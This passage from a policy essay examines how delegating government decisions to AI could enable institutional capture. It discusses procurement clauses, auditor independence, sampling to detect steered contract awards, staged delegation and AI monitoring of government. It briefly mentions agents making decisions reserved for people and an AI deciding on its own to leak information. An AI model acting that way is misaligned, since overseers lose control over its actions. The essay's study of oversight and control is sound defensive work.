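| Decisions move but ownership doesn't. | A supplier's influence ends with its contract. | Suppliers keep the records or the right to set rules after the contract ends. |
| Governments can reverse the transfer. | Agencies change suppliers or return to human staff without long interruptions. | Agencies renew at much higher prices because they can't run the service otherwise. |
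| One model reaches many institutions. | After a model update, decisions at many agencies shift in the same direction. | Agencies with the same model reach different decisions because they use their own rules and checks. |
| Captors need fewer people. | Governments spend less on citizens as AI revenue grows, or leaders carry out disputed orders with a handful of staff. | Employment and public services hold up even where AI can do most of the work. |

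The last row will take the longest to settle. Agencies could test the second row now by switching off a system for a day to see whether their staff can still do the work.

### Could AI make capture harder?

The case for going slowly assumes that the existing institution is worth protecting. America's old airline regulator and Ukraine's first sale of Kryvorizhstal showed that some aren't, and in such cases delay protects whoever already has control. The fair comparison is therefore between the AI system and the office as it really works. If officials already steer contracts to their friends, even a flawed system may be an improvement, provided the same officials don't write its instructions.

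AI can also check far more decisions than people can. Suppose a government signs 10,000 contracts a year, 100 of them rigged, and its auditors have time to examine 200. If they choose at random, they will find about two rigged contracts. If an AI system first reads all 10,000, flags 80 of the rigged ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest ones, the auditors will have a list of 278. If they examine 200 of these at random, they will find about 58 rigged contracts.

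The advantage could be even greater when fraud involves many companies. A system that could read the books of all of China's "briefcase companies" would quickly have found the same steel passing from one to the next.

However, someone still has to act on a list of suspicious contracts. People at Anthropic read very few of the transcripts that its monitors flag, and a captured government could likewise ignore its auditors' list. It could also tell the system to leave certain companies out. Corrupt suppliers would also learn what the system looks for. The benefit depends on outsiders having access to the contracts and on auditors being able to act without the government's permission.

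Who owns the auditor also matters. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hopes that AI could make democracies stronger protectors of individual freedom. The paper calls the idea inspiring but warns that such statements are also part of a campaign that serves the companies that own the technology.

### Is AI spreading slowly enough for rules to catch up?

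Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing better models, developing useful products, people deciding to adopt them, and slower changes spreading through whole industries. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a better model doesn't change a hospital's procedures within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations. If they are right, most governments have time to write rules and see how those rules work.

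Past technologies often took decades to spread. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that electricity took about 40 years to reach 70 percent of American households and the telephone about 60, although newer technologies have tended to spread faster. Generative AI reached nearly 53 percent of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI, but trying a chatbot is much easier than wiring a house.

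Business use is lower but growing quickly. Census figures in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, show that 17.3 percent of American businesses used AI in November 2025 and 24.6 percent in early October 2026. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points each month, it will pass half around the end of 2029. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) shows that the share among companies with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 percent in February to 40.7 percent in October. Older Census figures are much lower, partly because until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services.

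Most of this use is still shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and that most firms used it to help with tasks. Only 2 percent reported job cuts, though employment tended to be falling at firms that used AI more extensively in their operations. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Respondents used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

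AI adoption in 2026 is therefore faster than the electricity comparison suggests, but Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim still holds for most of the economy. Companies have adopted AI but handed over few decisions to it, and the opportunity for capture comes from letting AI make decisions.

The main exception is AI companies, which handed a large part of their own research to AI in under a year. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, could make the framework a poor guide to the future, but he doubts that any single lab achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

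National averages can also hide the transfers of control that matter most for capture. If a tax authority, a procurement agency and a benefits office all delegated their decisions to AI next year, the share of businesses using AI would not change. Rules can arrive too late, as Czech securities regulation did. Slow diffusion gives most institutions time to prepare, but it does little for the first to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would look much weaker if several large agencies let AI make most of their final decisions within two or three years, and stronger if the UAE reached its deadline with agents that mostly draft letters for clerks.

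## Which safeguards carry over to AI?

Contract terms, disclosure and outside audit carry over to AI best, because a government can apply them each time it buys or renews a system. But by December 2026, only the contract terms were in force in the United States, and the other measures were voluntary promises or proposals. Giving citizens shares in AI companies could spread the income from AI, but the history of vouchers suggests it would do little to spread control.

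| Proposal | How it could limit capture | Status in December 2026 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing terms | Agencies can test a model and stop using it. | In force since 19 October | Suppliers may answer for models they don't control, and officials may misuse the tests. |
| Several suppliers | Agencies can compare systems and switch. | Up to each agency | It costs more, and rival products may use the same model. |
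| Reports on handoff | Governments learn which decisions people still make. | Proposed | Companies could hold back the most useful evidence. |
| Outside auditors | Someone other than the company checks its controls. | Promised by six companies | The companies hire the auditors. |
| Pacing | Outsiders have time to test a model before it helps build the next one. | Proposed | The rules could protect leading companies from rivals. |
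| Shares for citizens | People receive income from AI even if they lose their jobs. | Proposed | Small shareholders rarely control a company. |

### Terms in government contracts

The GSA, the US government's purchasing agency, has written a standard clause for buying large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It issued the clause as a deviation from its usual regulations so that contracting officers could use it before the agency made a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause covers AI that the government buys, but generally not AI that a contractor uses internally.

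GSA's final AI contract clause lets an agency run its own automated tests on a model and suspend its use at any time. GSA's June draft had allowed a suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. The supplier must report within seven days any change that makes the model materially more biased, less safe or less accurate. The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

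These terms reduce the supplier's information advantage, but leaving can still be expensive. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke it, the supplier's share of the shutdown costs can't exceed 25 percent of the order's value. For example, if the order was worth $4 million and shutting the system down costs $3 million, the supplier pays at most $1 million and the agency pays at least $2 million.

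Suppliers objected strongly to the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, whose software can run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold Palantir responsible for models it does not control. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia said the draft put duties on developers of open models who might never see government data. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called such duties unworkable and asked GSA to phase in the clause.

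GSA then limited the subcontractor duties to subcontractors that handle government data. This limit suits the suppliers, but it is also sensible. The companies made their case in public comments, where anyone could answer them, and GSA also adopted a test much like one a law professor had suggested. Lobbying of this kind isn't enough to show capture.

Officials could also misuse the clause. It lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", although he considered the final version much less open to political abuse than earlier drafts. Both comments appear in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders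 react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Agencies could reduce the risk of misuse by publishing their test questions and results after each round of testing and writing new questions for the next.

The clause governs what agencies buy but doesn't cover how they may use AI to choose contract winners. No federal acquisition rule addressed that use in October 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

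State governments have made less progress. In *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Kim and Kesari examined AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77 percent of the provisions were boilerplate, while 5.3 percent dealt with transparency and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability. Some of the contracts last ten years or more. They recommend standard clauses on responsible use, closer review of riskier systems, and a fact sheet that suppliers must provide when they win a contract and at each renewal.

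The second fact sheet may matter more than the first, because by then the agency may depend on the supplier. But many agencies lack staff who can judge what a supplier tells them. States often adopt contracts that another state negotiated, which saves money but can lock them all into the same bad terms.

Purchasing rules don't help if a government doesn't class its deals with AI companies as purchases. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026), British officials describe their arrangements with AI companies as "collaborations" rather than procurement because they intend to develop the tools further. These rules should therefore apply whenever a company's system helps to decide cases, even if the company provides it free.

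### More than one supplier

An agency that already works with two suppliers can leave one of them more easily. It can also compare their systems by having the second reassess cases that the first has decided. If the systems usually agree but differ whenever a particular company bids, someone should investigate.

Comparing two suppliers' products is worth little if both run on the same model, since a bias in that model would affect both. Contracts should therefore identify the underlying model and require the supplier to say when it changes. The agency should also keep its records and instructions in a form that either system can use.

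Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another way for an agency to avoid depending on a developer, because the developer can't cut off a copy that the agency already has. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, made a similar argument in a July 2026 letter, though they have an obvious interest in the matter. An agency that runs its own model needs the staff and computers for it, and could still end up depending on whichever contractor maintains the system.

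### Reports on what people still decide

Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's AI standards centre to decide what AI companies must report about handoff. Companies could report to the government in confidence, publish the information in their safety reports, or do both. The proposed measures include:

- the share of deliberately planted faults that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss;
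- the time between an agent's action and a person fixing the problem;
- the computing power that agents can use for experiments without asking anyone;
- the decisions that the company reserves for people, and any that an agent made anyway.

Planting faults in the agents' proposals tests whether the people approving them are reading them. A count of approvals can't show this, because a 100% approval rate could mean either that the agents are doing excellent work or that nobody is reading the proposals. Airport security in the United States uses the same method, projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays to see how many they notice.

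Measuring how long fixes take would show when reviewers can't keep up. If an incident produced 5,000 alerts and people could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. A company would probably speed up in an emergency, but outsiders don't know by how much.

Planted faults can also give overly favourable results, because people are more careful when they suspect a test. A more serious problem is that companies control most of the evidence. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, a planned check on how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped partway through. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run and that independent assessors should examine what companies report.

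The standard is mainly about losing control to misaligned AI, so it would need additions to reveal capture. A company could leave every important decision to humans and still let one executive make them all. The company should also have to report who can change a model's instructions, who can use its strongest models without restrictions, and who can overrule the safety staff.

### Who hires the auditors?

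On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have four layers of protection: internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

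The accord had no dates until December, when Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first board reviews by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the audit has not begun.

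The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies will hire the auditors themselves, so presumably they will also pay them. Microsoft's assessors in the FedRAMP case were in the same position. An auditor who hopes to win next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year, even if nobody asks for leniency.

Some auditors want stricter rules for their own profession. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), one argues that careless competitors will otherwise undercut firms that do the work properly. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose firm sells this kind of assessment, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. The concern is reasonable, but established firms would also gain from licensing rules that kept newcomers out.

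Rules on independence can have gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the guidelines of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI. Bak-Coleman says the forum's employment check doesn't cover recent jobs at the company, past consulting or pending job offers. The guidelines also can't stop evaluators worrying that a harsh report will lose them access next time. Bak-Coleman calls such evaluations captured, but the gaps show only that capture would be easy. Proving capture would require evidence that a company had used one of these gaps to influence a result.

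It would be better if a public body chose the auditors and paid them from a fee on all the companies. The body could also guarantee auditors access for several years and publish their main findings. Companies could then no longer replace a strict auditor, although the industry might try to capture the public body. Auditing methods also need work, since AI systems are changing faster than the ways of evaluating them, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026).

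### How many decisions should an auditor check?

An honest auditor can still miss capture by checking too few decisions. Suppose an AI system steers 0.5 percent of an agency's awards to a favoured company. Each randomly chosen award has a 99.5 percent chance of being clean, so the chance that a sample of 50 contains only clean awards is 0.995^50, or about 78 percent. Even if auditors recognise every steered award they see, a sample of 50 will reveal at least one only 22 percent of the time. A sample of 1,000 will do so 99 percent of the time.

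The next table shows the chance of finding at least one steered award if the auditors are less perceptive.

| Awards checked | Auditors recognise every steered award | They recognise half | They recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 12% | 2% |
| 200 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 92% | 39% |

A steered contract award may look normal on its own, so auditors need to see the losing bids, the scoring rules and the model's instructions. It is therefore better to check 200 awards thoroughly than 1,000 badly.

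A small team could check 50 awards a week and reach 1,000 in 20 weeks, but by then the system would have been steering awards for nearly five months. A single bad award may not be enough to show steering, since the supplier can call it a mistake. A sample of 1,000 would contain about five bad awards on average, which might be enough to reveal that the same company kept winning.

### Tests and waiting periods

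Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law on the pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require leading companies to assess risks, allow outside tests and have evaluators working inside them. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

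The waiting period could limit capture as well as accidents, because it would give outsiders time to examine a model before its developer used it to get further ahead. But a 90-day wait would achieve very little if evaluators had no access to the model.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Stigler's theory gives the charge some support, since established firms often benefit from rules that are expensive to follow. Suppose the required tests cost $30 million per model. That is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company with $30 billion in sales, but 10 percent for a rival with $300 million. The rival might be exempt from the rules while its models were weak, then face the full cost just as it caught up.

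The waiting period would hold back the company with the strongest model, while rivals further behind could keep working. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for that part of the plan.

Sacks's charge is therefore plausible for some of the rules, but unproven. The proposal isn't law, and a company can favour a rule that benefits both itself and the public. The charge would be more convincing if Anthropic or its allies lobbied for a test that only they could afford, for exemptions for models they had already built, or for seats on the standards body. The White House accord carries a similar risk, because its signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for their own industry.

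A waiting period would also be hardest to keep when it mattered most, because the faster AI research moves, the more progress a company gives up by waiting the same amount of time. Companies would then have a strong reason to claim that a new model is only slightly stronger than the last. Enforcing the wait would require the kind of information about internal models that Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report.

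The power to block training is also risky. A government could use it to stop a dangerous project, or to punish a company whose owner had supported the opposition, much as Putin's government used tax law against Yukos. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would make such abuse harder.

### Shares for citizens

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a national fund in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Large American companies would pay a yearly tax, in shares, of 2.5 percent of their market value, and landowners would pay a similar tax in cash. The fund would distribute money and shares to every adult.

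Altman also wanted to stop people from selling or borrowing against their future payments. In the Russian voucher programme, many people who needed cash sold their vouchers cheaply. A family that has just lost its income to AI might do the same with its future payments if it were allowed to.

A ban on selling future payments would protect a family's income but would not give the family much say in how an AI company is run. Suppose the company has 100 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founders own another 10 million shares with 20 votes each. They hold 9 percent of the shares but 67 percent of the votes. If a citizens' fund acquires 22 million of the ordinary shares, the public owns 20 percent of the company but has only 7 percent of the votes.

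Giving the fund more votes would transfer power to whoever managed it, as happened with the Czech voucher funds. A government that appointed the managers of an AI fund could gain influence over the country's most important companies without most citizens noticing.

The founders could also move profits out of the fund's reach by tunnelling, as in the Czech glassworks example. Before it buys shares, a citizens' fund therefore needs the same disclosure rules and active regulator as any other small shareholder.

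Public ownership would also give the government a reason to protect AI companies. If a fifth of their profits went to voters, the public might oppose an expensive safety rule. Norway's oil fund avoids much of this problem by investing abroad, but a country that wants a share of its own AI companies can't do that. A citizens' fund is a reasonable response to the loss of wages, but other safeguards would have to protect people's say in how institutions are run.

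### How an agency could delegate in stages

A hypothetical agency awards 240 contracts a week through 30 contracting officers, who each handle eight. It wants an AI system to take over small purchases, and moves through three stages.

| Stage | Who decides | What the agency needs to see before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, for six months | Officers record their choice before they see the system's. | Outside reviewers, who don't know which choice is which, find the system's at least as good. |
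| Decisions under review, for a year | The system proposes a winner, and an officer can reject it. | Officers reject at least 80 percent of the faulty proposals that the agency plants. |
| Limited authority, for a year at a time | The system awards contracts worth less than $50,000. | Audits find no steering, and staff can still do the work. Otherwise the authority lapses. |

In the advice stage, officers have to make their own choice before seeing the system's recommendation, because people who see a recommendation tend to follow it. When an officer and the system disagree, the agency learns something about both.

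During the second stage, the agency plants 40 faulty proposals and withdraws each one before anyone signs a contract. Some contain an odd tender requirement that only one company can meet. If officers reject 36, they are reading the files carefully. If they reject only ten, they are approving most proposals without much thought, and the agency should go back to advice.

In the third stage, the system takes over 144 small purchases a week and leaves the other 96 to 12 officers. The agency moves the remaining 18 officers to other work instead of dismissing them. Every three months it switches the system off for a week, and those 18 officers return to their old jobs. If they can handle only 108 of the 144 purchases, they are at 75 percent of their former capacity. The agency has set a minimum of 90 percent, so it has to retrain them before it can renew the system's authority.

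Four test weeks a year for 18 people use 72 weeks of staff time, about one and a half full-time jobs. Keeping those people also spares the agency a long backlog if it cancels the contract. But the scheme is cheap only if the agency has useful work for them the rest of the time. A department that has already cut its staff, as Rojas described at the Department of Agriculture, would have to hire people back first.

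The decision to renew the authority should belong to an inspector who doesn't report to the agency's director and whose budget doesn't depend on the savings. Otherwise the director could just sign a renewal every year. People should also keep control of the scoring rules, the grounds for disqualifying a bidder and any decision to make a tender secret. Prosecutors in Albania allege that officials rigged tenders by misusing these powers.

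If the model changes in an important way, the system should go back to the second stage, because tests of the old version may not apply to the new one. Repeating the stage would also make it harder for a supplier to behave well during the trial and introduce a bias later.

### When safeguards conflict

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, points out that a measure against one danger can make another worse. Restricting the strongest models to a few trusted users may help prevent a biological weapons attack, but it gives those users an advantage over everyone else. Giving many people access reduces that advantage, but may also give an attacker access to the models.

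He does not think either extreme would work. He favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks, and is wary of anything that reduces competition among AI companies or reserves advanced models for a select few. For example, a company could block detailed help with making pathogens while still letting journalists use the same model to study government contracts. But narrow rules are harder to write, and some dangers may not be measurable until they have caused harm.

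Other safeguards conflict in similar ways. Publishing an auditor's full evidence would help outsiders check it, but might also help rival companies or criminals. Using several suppliers makes an agency less dependent on any one of them, but gives more companies access to its data. In both cases a limited version may be enough. An auditor could show the full evidence to a second auditor and publish only the conclusions. An agency could let its backup supplier see a sample of old cases with the names removed.

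Barak also disagrees with people who would rely on an AI system's good character to prevent abuses of power. He doesn't want an AI to decide for itself when to leak classified information, and he notes that a system working on a secret project may know too little to recognise an illegal plan. He would rather give courts, legislators, the press and citizens strong AI systems of their own to monitor the government. An AI monitor could read far more classified material than any human inspector, because its operators could erase its memory afterwards. The department under inspection must not write the monitor's instructions, or it could tell the monitor what to overlook.
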